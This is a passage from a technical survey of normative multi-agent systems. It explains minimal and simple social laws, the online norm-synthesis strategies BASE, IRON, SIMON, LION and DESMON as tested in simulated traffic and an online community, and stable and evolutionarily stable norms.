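Liveness goals make the task harder, because each agent must still have a plan that works. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that, given a useful law, deciding whether it remains useful after lifting a single ban is NP-hard. In their construction, agent 2 starts with two actions, x and d, and the law forbids d. If agent 2 does x, agent 1 reaches its goal in one move. If agent 2 does d, it then picks one of several ways to behave, and agent 1 can find out which only by acting and observing what happens.

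The law remains useful without the ban on d exactly when agent 1 has a plan that succeeds against all of these behaviours. Deciding whether such a plan exists is known as planning while learning, and it is NP-hard. Giving one agent a little more freedom can therefore make planning very hard for another.

The task takes only polynomial time if each agent's goal is to carry out one fixed plan from a known starting point. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's algorithm has four steps:

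1. Run agent 2 through its plan. At each step, consider every state that agent 1 could have reached by then and every action available to it there.
2. If agent 2 would still arrive at the next state in its plan, keep agent 1's action legal and record where it takes agent 1.
3. Otherwise, ban the action.
4. Swap the agents and repeat.

For each test, the algorithm looks up the result of one joint move, so it does no planning. Suppose car B's plan puts it in the middle of a junction only at step 3. The algorithm bans A only from moves that would put it there at step 3. A can still cross earlier, cross later or park. However, this setting has no safety goals, and the law protects only agents that keep to their plans. If A and B both abandon theirs, they may still collide.

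If the aim is instead to have the fewest bans, and k agents each act only once, approximation algorithms for hitting sets guarantee a law with at most k times the minimum number of bans. Shi and Naumov prove that guaranteeing any smaller multiple is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing assumption in complexity theory, is true.

### Simplicity

A minimal law may require abilities that an agent lacks. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give the example of a country road with one lane in each direction. A law that lets drivers overtake when nothing is coming the other way restricts them less than a complete ban on overtaking. But drivers must be able to see oncoming cars to follow it, so a ban may be better at night with poor headlamps.

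The definition of simplicity groups together all the states in which a law permits an agent the same actions. To obey the law, an agent has to tell the groups apart, but not the states within a group. One useful law is simpler than another if its groups result from merging groups of the other law. A law is simple if no useful law is simpler. On the ring, the clockwise law has a single group because it permits the same action everywhere. The less restrictive law has three groups, one for each row of the table.

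A simple law need not be strict, since a law that permitted everything everywhere would also have only one group. Simplicity concerns what an agent must perceive, so it differs slightly from compactness, which concerns the number of norms and their conditions. Simple laws may often be compact too, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect them to be quicker to learn and shorter to write down.

Simple laws can be hard to find. Deciding whether any useful law has just one group per agent is NP-hard, even if all agents must follow the same rules. The same decision takes polynomial time in a class of systems where another agent can ruin a move but not otherwise change its result, provided that few actions are available in every state. For example, if an agent has about a million states and 20 actions available in all of them, a program can test all 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of actions that a shared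 law could permit everywhere.

### When the two criteria agree

No law for the ring is both minimal and simple. Any useful law with several groups is more complicated than the clockwise law, which merges all the groups into one. A law with one group cannot be minimal. Since permitting several actions everywhere leads to collisions, it has to prescribe a single action everywhere, which is stricter than necessary when the neighbouring stations are empty.

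On a grid, the same law can be both minimal and simple. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz analyse a law related to Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws, for robots that know their own position but cannot see each other. The law divides the states into five groups. In four of them a robot must move up, down, left or right respectively, and in the fifth it may choose between up and left. The law is simple because merging groups would make some cell unreachable or allow collisions. It is also minimal, since permitting any further action would allow collisions.

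Much of the difference comes from what the robots can sense. The ring's minimal law allows extra actions only when a robot can see that there is room, and each such condition adds a distinction the robot must make. If the robots could not sense their surroundings, no extra action would be safe, and the clockwise law would be both minimal and simple.

The link is also closer for policies, which are laws that permit exactly one action in each state. Not every useful policy is simple. A robot that follows a snaking path over a grid needs the actions "forward", "left" and "right", but it can replace each left turn with three right turns. This gives the policy two groups of states instead of three, although turning left takes longer and the robots must start far enough apart.

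Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that, in systems where another agent can ruin a move but not otherwise change its result, changing the rules for one agent alone cannot simplify a minimal policy. If a different action at some point on the agent's path also led to its goal, the law could have permitted both actions, so it would not have been minimal. The proof does not rule out simplifying the policy by changing the rules for several agents at once.

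## Creating norms at runtime from observed conflicts

To check whether a law is minimal or simple, a designer must go through the agents' possible states and strategies. Nobody can list these for an open system, and its agents may be unable or unwilling to work out norms themselves. Morales therefore has an outside observer create norms while the system runs. The observer sees what the agents do but doesn't inspect their code or need their help. The agents only have to understand the norms it publishes, and they remain free to break them.

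This observer, the "norm synthesis machine", has three parts: a store of every norm created so far, a few operations that add, activate or deactivate norms, and a strategy that determines when to apply each operation. The active norms form the normative system. According to Morales, earlier regulators of this kind only adjusted norms that a designer had supplied, whereas this one can start with none. Its simplest strategy is called BASE.

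### From a collision to a norm

BASE compares each state of the system with the state before it. Suppose car A, coming from the west, and car B, coming from the south, both drive on and collide in the middle of a junction. BASE then takes five steps:

1. It detects the conflict, using a function written for traffic that reports any cell with two cars in it.
2. It checks whether an active norm applied to either car just before the crash. If one did, BASE creates nothing for now, because the crash may only mean that someone broke a good norm.
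3. It goes back one step and recovers what each car could see. A had empty cells to its left and in front, and a car heading left on its right. B had empty cells in front and to its right, and a car heading right on its left.
4. It picks one car as responsible, say A, and infers from A's change of position that its action was "go".
5. It forbids that action to every car in the same situation: ⟨{left(empty), front(empty), right(car heading left)}, prohibited(go)⟩.

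The result is the rule "give way to the car on your right" for one arrangement of cars. If BASE had picked B, the rule would have been "give way to the car on your left", which also prevents this collision. The choice matters more when one car runs into the back of another waiting in a jam. If BASE picks the waiting car, it forbids cars to stand still in a jam, which does not prevent such collisions.

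To make better choices, BASE uses case-based reasoning, a technique that solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Each case contains the scene before a conflict, the conflict itself, the car that BASE picked and a score for that choice. This score is the score of the resulting norm, so human experts don't have to grade the cases. In traffic, the similarity of two scenes is the share of cells with the same contents, regardless of how the junction is rotated.

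When a new conflict occurs, BASE looks for a case more than 90% similar to it and picks the car in the corresponding position. If no case is that similar, it picks a car at random. If the most similar case is identical to the new one, the norm from that case must have failed and become inactive, so BASE picks a different car.

### Scoring a norm

A new norm is only a guess, so BASE keeps a record of what happens whenever it applies. Here is an invented record for the give-way norm, covering 100 occasions with one car each:

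| | No collision follows | Collision follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Car obeys the norm** | 85 | 5 |
| **Car breaks the norm** | 3 | 7 |

(A car that obeys may still crash, for example because the car behind runs into it.) Two ratios summarise the record. Effectiveness is the share of obedient acts that no conflict follows, and necessity is the share of violations that a conflict does follow:

- effectiveness = 85 / (85 + 5) ≈ 0.94
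- necessity = 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70

BASE combines the two into a single score, the share of all occasions that count in the norm's favour. Here, those are the 85 times the norm was obeyed safely and the 7 times a violation ended in a crash, so the score is 92/100 = 0.92. BASE calculates this ratio at each time step when the norm applies and averages the latest 100 ratios. In the experiments, it deactivated a norm if the average fell below 0.2, so this norm would easily stay active.

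A norm can get a high merged score even when it is unnecessary. Morales gives the example of a norm requiring cars to remain stopped forever, which is highly effective and highly unnecessary. Suppose its effectiveness is 1 and its necessity is 0. If a fraction v of cars break the norm, its score in this example is (1 − v) × effectiveness + v × necessity, which equals 1 − v. The norm scores 0.9 if one car in ten breaks it, and BASE would drop it only if more than 80% of cars broke it.

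Later strategies in the dissertation therefore keep the two scores separate. After each time step in which agents obeyed the norm, they update its effectiveness:

new score = (1 − γ) × old score + γ × r

Here r is the ratio observed in that step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the score changes. The same formula updates necessity after violations. If effectiveness starts at 0.5 and γ is 0.1, it rises to 0.55 when a car obeys the norm without crashing, then falls to 0.495 if the next act of obedience leads to a crash.

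### BASE in simulated traffic

Morales tested BASE on two crossing roads laid out on a 21 × 21 grid. Three cars entered at each time step and drove towards random destinations, which kept 41 to 48% of the cells occupied. Each car could see only the three cells in front of it (left, centre and right). Each cell could hold one of six things, so there were 6³ = 216 possible norms and more than 10⁶⁵ possible normative systems. Every car broke norms with the same fixed probability.

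A run converged if, for 5,000 time steps, the norms stayed the same and no collision occurred in a situation without an applicable norm. A converged run could still have collisions in situations that a norm covered.

In a sample run with a violation rate of 10%, the first collision happened at step 12, and BASE created the last of its 16 norms at step 309. Six of them required cars to give way to the left, five to give way to the right, and five to keep their distance from the car in front. Giving way to one side would have been enough. BASE didn't detect this redundancy because it scores each norm on its own, and a norm can seem useful even if another makes it redundant.

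At a violation rate of 10%, all 100 runs converged and produced only seven different normative systems, two of which accounted for 81 runs. At 30%, 72% of runs converged. None did at higher rates, though the dissertation gives the cut-off as 30% in one chapter and 40% in the next.

This happened because BASE deactivated a norm as soon as its score fell below 0.2, even if the score had dropped briefly by chance and the norm did well over the long run. The next collision then brought the norm back. In one run with a 40% violation rate, BASE went through 251 normative systems without settling on any, so the cars' rules kept changing. IRON, a later strategy, drops a norm only when a whole band around its recent average lies below the threshold, and it converged in at least 78% of runs with violation rates of 40 to 60%.

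BASE also avoids the huge search that makes off-line synthesis hard. Its computation per time step grows with the number of new conflicts times the number of stored cases, plus the number of agents times the number of norms. The tradeoff is that it does not guarantee the best available norms.

### How much evidence to wait for

In the second test setting, the conflicts are complaints instead of collisions. A hundred simulated users represent the most active 1% of an online community of 10,000. They post and view items in a forum, a news section and a multimedia section. Moderate users post only acceptable content and complain about spam, pornography, violence and insults. Spammers post only spam and never complain about it. Each complaint counts as a conflict, and the user who posted the item is responsible, so the observer doesn't have to guess who caused it.

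Only necessity can be scored here, because a user who obeys a norm by not posting leaves nothing to observe. If 30% of users are moderate, about 30% of views of spam lead to complaints, so a ban on spam has a necessity of about 0.3. The threshold for keeping a norm therefore works like a required share of votes, and at a threshold of 0.5 a ban is kept only if more than half the users object to spam.

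IRON and another strategy, SIMON, publish a norm after the first complaint. If the share of users who object is below the threshold, the norm soon scores as unnecessary and both strategies drop it, then restore it after the next complaint. Morales designed DESMON to break this cycle. It stores a new norm without publishing it and scores the norm's necessity as if it were in force. In the experiments, DESMON published a norm once the norm had at least 50 necessity scores and its current score was more than 0.05 above the threshold. It discarded the norm if the score was more than 0.05 below the threshold. With a minimum of one score instead of 50, DESMON would react as quickly as the other strategies.

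The experiments covered communities with 30, 50 and 70% moderate users and five thresholds, with 100 runs of each combination. When the share of moderate users was above the threshold, DESMON converged to a single norm that banned everyone from posting spam in any section. When it was below, DESMON converged to an empty set of norms, whereas IRON and SIMON never converged. When the share equalled the threshold, none of the three strategies converged.

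A normative system can be stable and still leave most users unhappy. In one run, 70% of users objected to spam, but the threshold was 0.9. DESMON created 90 norms, one for each of the 30 spammers in each of the three sections, but published none of them, so these users still had to put up with the spam.

Acting too soon therefore produces rules that few users want and that keep changing, while acting too late allows harm to continue. If 70% of cars that drive on in A's situation crashed and DESMON waited for 50 such cars, there would be about 35 collisions before it required cars to give way. Morales recommends quick reactions in traffic and patience in online communities. The experiments support the advice about online communities better than the advice about traffic, because DESMON was tried only in the online community and only with a minimum of 50 scores. They don't show how little evidence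 would have been enough, or how many collisions a delay would cause.

### What the observer must know in advance

The loop is the same in both settings, but someone has to write the functions that describe a state, detect conflicts and recover what each agent perceived and did. The observer therefore needs to know what the agents can perceive, even though it doesn't need their code. This is a reasonable requirement if all cars have similar sensors, but harder to meet if manufacturers use different ones.

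The definition of a conflict also determines which problems the observer can find. In the traffic tests only collisions count, so two cars that wait for each other forever don't count as a conflict. Treating user complaints as conflicts partly solves this problem, since the designer doesn't have to decide which content is unacceptable. But the quality of the norms then depends on the quality of the complaints, and users could complain about harmless posts to get them banned.

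BASE also assumes that one agent caused the conflict by one visible action in the previous step. Morales points out that this fails in a pile-up, where the first crash causes others several steps later. BASE would look for a culprit among the last cars to collide, which may have been unable to stop. Looking further back makes the search much larger. If four cars each take one action per step, there are four possible causes one step back and 20 over five steps. If any combination of those 20 actions could be the cause, there are more than a million possibilities. Morales leaves this extension to future work.

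Reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and learn which ones bring reward, is one way to rely less on conflicts defined by a designer. Abdul Kadir, Selamat and Krejcar (2024), in *Norm Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents With Synthesized Normative Rules*, start from a system that extracts rules from what such agents have learned. They feed the rules back to the agents by adjusting the values the agents assign to their actions. This improved performance only when the rules had been synthesised off-line and then edited, so the runtime version has not yet been shown to help. Part of the designer's task also shifts from defining conflicts to choosing rewards.

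Other work changes the observer's goal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reviews a method by Riad and Golpayegani that also creates norms at runtime from past cases, but chooses them using a utility function that combines the objectives of the system and its agents. This suits systems in which preventing conflicts is only one of several goals. The same review describes a different framework that revises norms at the agents' request. An evolutionary system detects conflicts much as BASE does, but searches for norms that self-interested agents will keep to.

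Language models can write a norm before any conflict has occurred. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to turn a manager's goal into a single norm, with a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a means of enforcement and a way to appeal. The prompt also lists the actions available to the agents and the evidence they can observe, so a person still has to describe the setting. A norm written this way could prevent the first crash at a junction. But it would be untested, so an observer would still have to check whether cars that obey it collide less often.

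## Fewer norms and more freedom: compactness and liberality

A normative system that prevents every collision can still be a poor one. The 16 norms in BASE's sample run have three conditions each, so a car may have to check 48 conditions before it moves. The norms also forbid more than necessary. Some require a car to give way to its left and others to its right, so when cars A and B meet at the junction, both must stop, although one could safely drive on.

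Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *IRON* (2013), wanted norms to be necessary as well as effective, to avoid over-regulation. After BASE, the IRON and SIMON strategies reduced the number of norms by merging them, and LION also removed prohibitions that the cars did not need.

### Merging norms with a hierarchy of terms

Merging relies on a hierarchy of terms, which a person draws up in advance. In Morales's example, "emergency vehicle" covers ambulances, police cars and fire engines, and "private vehicle" covers cars and bikes. Both are kinds of "vehicle", and the top term, "anything", covers vehicles and empty cells. Suppose the observer has written three norms, each of which forbids a car to go when it sees the following:

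| | Left | In front | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Norm 1** | Ambulance | Car | Car |
| **Norm 2** | Police car | Car | Car |
| **Norm 3** | Fire engine | Car | Car |
| **Broader norm** | Emergency vehicle | Car | Car |

The three norms differ only in the left-hand cell, and "emergency vehicle" covers exactly the three terms that appear there. The broader norm can therefore replace all three without forbidding anything new. Morales measures compactness by the total number of conditions in the norms, and here that total falls from nine to three.

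A condition that allows "anything" is true in every situation, so the strategies delete it before they publish a norm. For example, if a car must stop for a car approaching from the left, whatever is in front and on the right, the published norm has only the condition about the left. The hierarchy in the traffic tests has two levels, with "anything" above six possible contents of a cell: a car heading in one of four directions, a wall, or nothing.

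### IRON: merging on full evidence

IRON (Intelligent Robust On-line Norm synthesis) merges norms only when it has evidence for every specific norm that the broader one would cover. It works as follows:

1. After a conflict, IRON creates a specific norm in the same way as BASE and publishes it.
2. It lists the broader norms it could get by moving one condition up one level in the hierarchy. For each, it lists the other norms that the broader norm would cover.
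3. It scores the effectiveness and necessity of every norm separately. Around the average of the latest 100 scores, it computes a band that extends one standard deviation either way.
4. It merges the norms on a list once they all exist, are active and perform well. In the traffic tests, the lower edge of the band had to be above 0.6 for effectiveness and above 0.4 for necessity.
5. If the upper edge of either band falls below 0.2, IRON deactivates the norm and undoes every merger that covers it.

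After merging specific norms into a broad one, IRON keeps the specific norms in its store and continues to score them, so it can detect when one part of the broad norm is failing. Suppose it has generalised its norms to "give way to any vehicle on the left", with cars in front and on the right as before, but giving way to bikes turns out not to prevent collisions. IRON splits "vehicle" into "emergency vehicle" and "private vehicle", splits "private vehicle" into "car" and "bike", and drops the norm about bikes, leaving one norm for emergency vehicles and one for cars.

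This is the basic trade-off between compactness and liberality. The single norm had three conditions and covered five kinds of vehicle, while the two that replace it have six conditions and cover four. Lifting one useless prohibition doubled the length of the rulebook, partly because the language of the norms cannot express exceptions. A single norm for "any vehicle except a bike" would forbid the same things.

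In a sample traffic run where cars broke 30% of the norms that applied to them, IRON first merged norms at step 20 and last did so at step 2,213. It ended with six norms and ten conditions. One norm covered every case of giving way to the left, three covered cases of giving way to the right, and two kept cars at a distance from the car in front. Cars that obeyed these norms caused no collisions.

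Morales also compared IRON with BASE over 100 runs at each violation rate. IRON's norms had 30 to 40% fewer conditions at violation rates of up to 20%, and up to 70% fewer at medium rates (an average of 10.5 conditions, compared with 36.2 for BASE). The 70% figure overstates IRON's advantage because BASE did not always settle on a final set of norms. It did so in most runs at the lowest medium rate but in none at the highest, where IRON's final norms were therefore compared with norms that were still changing.

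Requiring full evidence before merging norms is a problem when some of that evidence can never be obtained. In the online community with 30 spammers, IRON created 90 norms, one for each spammer in each of the three sections, and merged them into 30, one per spammer. To merge these into a ban for everybody, it would have needed a norm against each of the 100 users. Nobody complains about the 70 moderate users, so IRON never creates norms against them.

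### SIMON: merging on partial evidence

SIMON (Simple Minimal On-line Norm synthesis) doesn't wait for the missing norms. It creates and scores norms as IRON does, but merges them differently:

1. When a norm performs well, SIMON compares it with every other active norm.
2. Two norms can merge if they forbid the same action and each pair of corresponding conditions is either identical or has a common term above it in the hierarchy.
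3. SIMON replaces the conditions that differ with the most specific term that covers both. It cancels the merger if the result would cover a norm that it already knows to perform badly.
4. If the broad norm fails in some situation, SIMON writes out the specific norm for that situation and begins to score it.
5. If the specific norm continues to perform badly, SIMON deactivates it and undoes the mergers above it.

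For example, SIMON needs only norms about an ambulance and a police car on the left to create a norm about emergency vehicles, even if it has never encountered a fire engine. It generalises norms about an ambulance and a private car directly to "vehicle", which covers five kinds of vehicle, with evidence about only two of them.

That is the "shallow" version, which compares norms as they stand. The "deep" version also considers the specific cases that a broad norm covers. Suppose two norms apply when there is a car in front. The first covers an emergency vehicle on the left and a car on the right, and the second covers a fire engine on the left and a bike on the right. The shallow version can't merge them, because "emergency vehicle" already includes "fire engine". The deep version merges the fire-engine case of the first norm with the second norm. The merged norm covers a fire engine on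 the left and any private vehicle on the right.

SIMON can make serious mistakes when it has only partial evidence. In one traffic run, it merged all its norms at step 63 into a single norm that always prohibited going. Judged by compactness alone, this set is ideal because it has one norm and no conditions. SIMON split the norm into six at step 72 and reached its final set of five norms with seven conditions at step 8,301.

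The recovery depended on cars breaking norms. SIMON learns that a norm is unnecessary when a car breaks it and no collision follows, and in this run cars broke 30% of the norms that applied to them. If every car had obeyed, the traffic would have stood still without collisions, and SIMON would have had no evidence for withdrawing the norm. A designer who expects near-perfect obedience would therefore need another way to test broad norms, such as occasionally exempting a car.

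Morales ran IRON and each version of SIMON 200 times at a violation rate of 30%. The table gives averages for the settings that produced the fewest conditions, calculated from IRON's results and the percentage differences that Morales reports:

| | IRON | Shallow SIMON | Deep SIMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Conditions | 18.3 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Effectiveness | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
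| Necessity | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Time steps to converge | 6,324 | 7,371 | 7,220 |
| Different final rulebooks in 200 runs | 173 | 111 | 30 |

Deep SIMON cut the number of conditions by about 60% but took 14% longer to converge, partly because it had to detect and undo its own errors. It also created about 50% more norms than IRON before converging. Its results depended much less on chance. It reached the same rulebook in 141 of the 200 runs, while IRON never reached any rulebook more than four times. Merging more conditions at once helped the deep version slightly, but the shallow version did best when merging at most two, because larger mergers left fragments that were hard for it to recombine.

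In the online community, SIMON arrived at a single norm just three steps after the first complaints. The norm forbids everyone from posting spam in any section. SIMON briefly split it into 31 norms and then restored it. The single norm suits an open system better than IRON's 30 because it would apply to a new spammer from the first day, whereas IRON would have to wait for complaints about that user.

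### LION: removing norms that duplicate each other

SIMON's traffic norms still include both "give way to the left" and "give way to the right". In *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (2015), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues counted the specific prohibitions in SIMON's most common set of five norms. The norms contain 6, 6, 8, 4 and 4 prohibitions, or 18 in total after removing overlaps. Like BASE, SIMON scores each norm separately, so it can't detect that some of these prohibitions are redundant. If car A breaks "give way to the right" while car B also drives on, they crash, so the norm looks necessary. "Give way to the left" looks necessary for the same reason when B breaks it and A drives on.

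LION (Liberal On-line Norm synthesis) therefore examines norms in pairs. It considers specific norms that apply at the same moment to two cars that can see each other, and looks for two relationships:

- Two norms are substitutable if a conflict occurs when both cars break their norms, but not when at least one car obeys. "Give way to the right" for A and "give way to the left" for B are substitutable.
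- Two norms are complementary if a conflict occurs unless both cars obey. Suppose a third car is in the middle of the junction and may stop suddenly. A and B must then both hold back, since either could run into it.

For each pair of norms, LION records how often no conflict follows when both cars obey, when only the first obeys, and when only the second does. After at least 25 observations of each kind, it compares the three running averages. If they stay close together (for example, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94), it treats the norms as substitutable. If the average for joint obedience is more than 0.05 above each of the others (for example, 0.96 against 0.70 and 0.72), it treats them as complementary.

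This test leaves out part of the definition, because LION doesn't check what happens when both cars disobey. Two useless norms would therefore pass as substitutable. This does little harm, since dropping one of them is right anyway and LION should eventually remove the other for its low necessity score.

LION then has to choose which of two substitutable norms to drop. If only one of them is complementary to some other norm, it keeps that one, and if both are, it drops neither. If neither is, LION drops the norm whose removal would do less damage to the mergers above it. It calculates the damage by adding up, over all the broader norms that cover the norm in question,

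c × 10^ℓ

where c is the number of norms that the broader norm directly combines and ℓ is its level in the hierarchy of mergers. Suppose that a left-hand norm belongs to one merger of two norms at level 1, so its removal costs 2 × 10 = 20. A right-hand norm belongs to a similar merger, which in turn belongs to a merger of two norms at level 2, so its removal costs 20 + 2 × 100 = 220. LION drops the left-hand norm.

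In another 200 traffic runs for each strategy, SIMON produced the same five norms 179 times. LION's norms were more liberal than those five in 96% of its runs. On average, LION removed 90% of the substitutable pairs and kept all the complementary ones. The number of specific prohibitions fell by 21%, from 18 to about 14, and the norms were about as effective as before. LION took 28% longer to converge.

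The claim in the 2015 paper's abstract that compactness is maintained is true of the number of norms but not of their length. The number of conditions rose by 28%, from seven to nine in the most common rulebooks, because each time LION drops a specific norm, it has to split the broad norms that covered it.

LION also scores norms differently from SIMON. SIMON averages its scores twice, so they change slowly. In one example, the necessity of a useless norm fell below the threshold at the tenth evaluation, but the upper edge of SIMON's band was still above the threshold after 45 evaluations. LION uses a plain average of the latest 100 evaluations, so it can drop useless norms sooner. Some of the gain in liberality may come from this change, and Morales doesn't test it separately from the method of comparing pairs. The removal of 90% of the substitutable pairs is better evidence for that method.

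Morales describes two of the norms in LION's most common rulebook as giving way to the right. As printed, however, one of them applies when a car is approaching from the left and another is driving away to the right. This may be a misprint, but LION could produce such a mixture, because it makes a separate choice for each pair and need not favour the same side in every situation. A human designer might accept a few extra prohibitions to get a rule that is the same everywhere.

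The method doesn't help in the online community, because users there don't meet the way cars do and their norms don't form such pairs. Morales recommends SIMON for settings like this.

### Liberality, minimality and what the measures leave out

Liberality compares normative systems by what they forbid. If R(Ω) is the set of specific prohibitions that a system Ω stands for, then Ω is more liberal than Ω′ when R(Ω) is a proper subset of R(Ω′). Morales takes this comparison from earlier work by Ågotnes and colleagues, and it resembles the one behind Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's minimal laws. Under both comparisons, some systems can't be ranked. If one rulebook makes agents always give way to the left and another makes them always give way to the right, each forbids something the other allows, so neither is more liberal, just as neither of the two laws for the narrow road was more minimal.

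Minimality is a stronger claim than liberality because the designer checks every prohibition against a model of the whole system, which LION doesn't have. In LION's results, its norms usually forbid less than SIMON's, but some substitutable pairs remain, so more prohibitions could probably be removed. A useful law must also let cars reach their goals, but the observer doesn't check this, which is why SIMON could produce the norm "never go".

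Both of Morales's measures are counts, so neither reflects how much each item matters. Compactness counts "emergency vehicle" and "ambulance" as one condition each, although a car can apply the broader term only if it also has the hierarchy. The comparisons between the strategies omit travel times, so they don't show how much sooner cars arrive when the number of prohibitions falls from 18 to 14.

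A smaller set of norms can even prohibit more than a larger one. In the online community, SIMON's single norm stands for 300 prohibitions (100 users in three sections), while IRON's 30 norms stand for 90. IRON's norms are therefore more liberal by definition. But SIMON's 210 additional prohibitions apply to users who never wanted to post spam, so they don't stop those users from doing anything they wanted to do.

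Redundant norms can also act as a backup when agents disobey. Suppose A and B meet, each car breaks an applicable norm 30% of the time, independently of the other, and a car with no applicable norm always drives on. The outcomes of a single time step are then:

| | Both give-way norms | Only "give way to the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 9% | 30% |
| Both cars wait | 49% | 0% |
| Exactly one car crosses | 42% | 70% |

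With both norms in force, the cars collide only if both disobey (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). With one norm, they collide whenever A disobeys. If all cars obey, one norm is better because B crosses every time without a collision, whereas two norms leave both cars waiting. Dropping a substitutable norm is therefore clearly right when cars obey but risky when they disobey. The effectiveness scores don't show how risky it was in Morales's runs, because they cover only what happens after a car obeys.

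## Norms that self-interested agents will keep

In the last example, each car broke its norm 30% of the time, whatever it gained or lost. A self-interested agent breaks a norm when it benefits from doing so and keeps it otherwise. Wu and colleagues say it is urgent to relax the usual assumption that agents obey norms, but Fernandez and colleagues still make that assumption in 2026 and leave whether agents have an incentive to obey to future work.

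Sanctions can make a norm worth keeping, but somebody has to detect violations and impose the penalties. A stable norm doesn't need sanctions, because no agent gains by abandoning it while the others keep it.

### Stable social laws

*On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) defined stability for agents that judge each option by its worst possible outcome. This "maximin" reasoning suits an agent that must guarantee a result, such as a contractor whose pay depends on how many tasks it commits to completing.

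In a game between two agents, a social law leaves agent 1 a set S of permitted strategies and agent 2 a set T. Let U₁(s, T) be the lowest payoff agent 1 can get from strategy s while agent 2 keeps to T. The designer chooses a payoff t that the law should guarantee. The law is stable if it meets three conditions for agent 1, and the corresponding ones for agent 2:

- Some permitted strategy s guarantees at least t, so U₁(s, T) ≥ t.
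- No forbidden strategy guarantees more than the best permitted one.
- All permitted strategies guarantee the same payoff, so the agent has no reason to ignore any of them.

Take two cars that meet at a junction, one on the left and one on the right. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, give a car 0 if it crashes, 0.7 if it stops safely and 1 if it drives on safely (the left-hand car's reward comes first):

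| | Right-hand car goes | Right-hand car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-hand car goes** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.7 |
| **Left-hand car stops** | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

A law that makes the left-hand car stop and the right-hand car go is stable for t = 0.7 because either car would get less by breaking it. The left-hand car would get 0 instead of 0.7 by going, and the right-hand car would get 0.7 instead of 1 by stopping. A law that makes both cars stop also guarantees 0.7, but it is unstable because either car could get 1 by going.

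Both of these laws are conventions, since they leave each car only one strategy. Tennenholtz proves that some games have no stable convention but do have a stable law that leaves the agents a choice. In one example, two agents can each invest in A, B, C or D. Agent 2's payoffs are as follows:

| | Agent 1 invests in A | Agent 1 invests in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 invests in A or B** | Reasonable | Reasonable |
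| **Agent 2 invests in C** | Low | High |
| **Agent 2 invests in D** | High | Low |

If the law requires agent 1 to invest in A, agent 2 gains by switching to D. If it requires agent 1 to invest in B, agent 2 gains by switching to C. But if the law forbids only C and D, agent 2 can't predict whether agent 1 will choose A or B, so both C and D risk a low payoff and agent 2 has no reason to break the law. So a law can be too specific to be stable. This result depends on agent 2 being cautious, because an agent that thought A and B equally likely would switch if the average of the high and low payoffs exceeded the reasonable one.

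Other games have no stable law. In Tennenholtz's example, each agent has two actions, and agent 1 wants to match agent 2's choice while agent 2 wants to avoid a match. Whichever pair of actions the law prescribes, one agent gains by switching. Permitting both actions doesn't help, because all the payoffs are different and one action guarantees more than the other.

Tennenholtz also gives a simple test for games in which two agents draw if they choose the same option, and one can win only if the other loses. The test uses a graph with an arrow from each option to every option that beats it. A stable law that guarantees at least a draw exists if some option has no arrow leaving it, or if the options can be split into two groups with no arrow between options in the same group. Rock-paper-scissors fails the test and has no such law. In a game with four options in a circle, where each beats the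 next and draws with the one opposite, a law that permits only two opposite options is stable, because each forbidden option loses to one of them.

A program can easily find a stable convention by checking every pair of strategies, but finding a stable law is NP-complete. The proof again uses 3-SAT. Each clause has seven strategies, one for each way of making it true, and one tempting strategy whose payoff is high unless the other agent might play one of those seven. The law must therefore permit at least one of the seven for every clause, so that the tempting strategy is too risky. The permitted strategies must also agree on which variables are true, or the guaranteed payoff drops. Such a law exists only if all the clauses can be true at once.

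The problem takes polynomial time if one agent has n strategies and the other has only about log n. For example, if the first agent has 1,000 strategies and the second has 10, a program can go through all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of the second agent's strategies and work out which strategies to permit the first agent.

### Evolutionary stability and the replicator rule

Tennenholtz's definition doesn't explain how a population comes to follow a stable law. Evolutionary game theory, which combines game theory with population biology, offers one explanation. In its models, agents meet repeatedly, and strategies that do well become more common. This happens in biology because successful individuals have more offspring, and in agent societies because agents copy successful strategies.

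Let ρ(s, m) be the payoff to an agent that plays s against one that plays m. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative m, one of these conditions holds:

- ρ(s, s) > ρ(m, s), so a newcomer playing m does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself.
- ρ(s, s) = ρ(m, s) and ρ(s, m) > ρ(m, m), so the newcomer does equally well against the majority, but s does better against m than m does against itself.

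For two agents that share a network link, flooding is evolutionarily stable and restraint is not, because a newcomer that floods does better than the restrained majority. Evolutionary stability therefore does not guarantee a good outcome.

The replicator rule describes how a strategy's share of the population changes from one generation to the next:

F′ = F + F × (f − θ)

F is the strategy's current share of the population, F′ is its share at the next step, f is its fitness (its average payoff against the current population), and θ is the average fitness of the whole population. A strategy spreads if its fitness is above average and declines otherwise.

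### Rival norms at a junction

Morales and colleagues apply the replicator rule to norms. Their system starts with cars that have no norms and repeats four steps:

1. It detects a collision, much as BASE does, and records the situation just before it as a game.
2. It creates rival norms for the game and gives each one to an equal share of the cars. For two cars at a junction, the norms are "never give way", "give way to the right", "give way to the left" and "always give way".
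3. It records the rewards that cars get under each combination of norms and averages them, giving more weight to recent rewards.
4. It uses the replicator rule to increase the shares of the fitter norms, and redistributes the norms among the cars accordingly.

The system has to learn the payoffs because the games affect each other. A car that gives way at the junction may be hit by the car behind it, so the value of giving way depends on which norm the car behind follows.

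The worked example uses only two norms, each held by half the cars. Under "give way to the right", the car on the left stops. Under "never give way", it doesn't. The payoffs therefore depend only on the left-hand car's norm:

| | Right-hand car: never give way | Right-hand car: give way to the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-hand car: never give way** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
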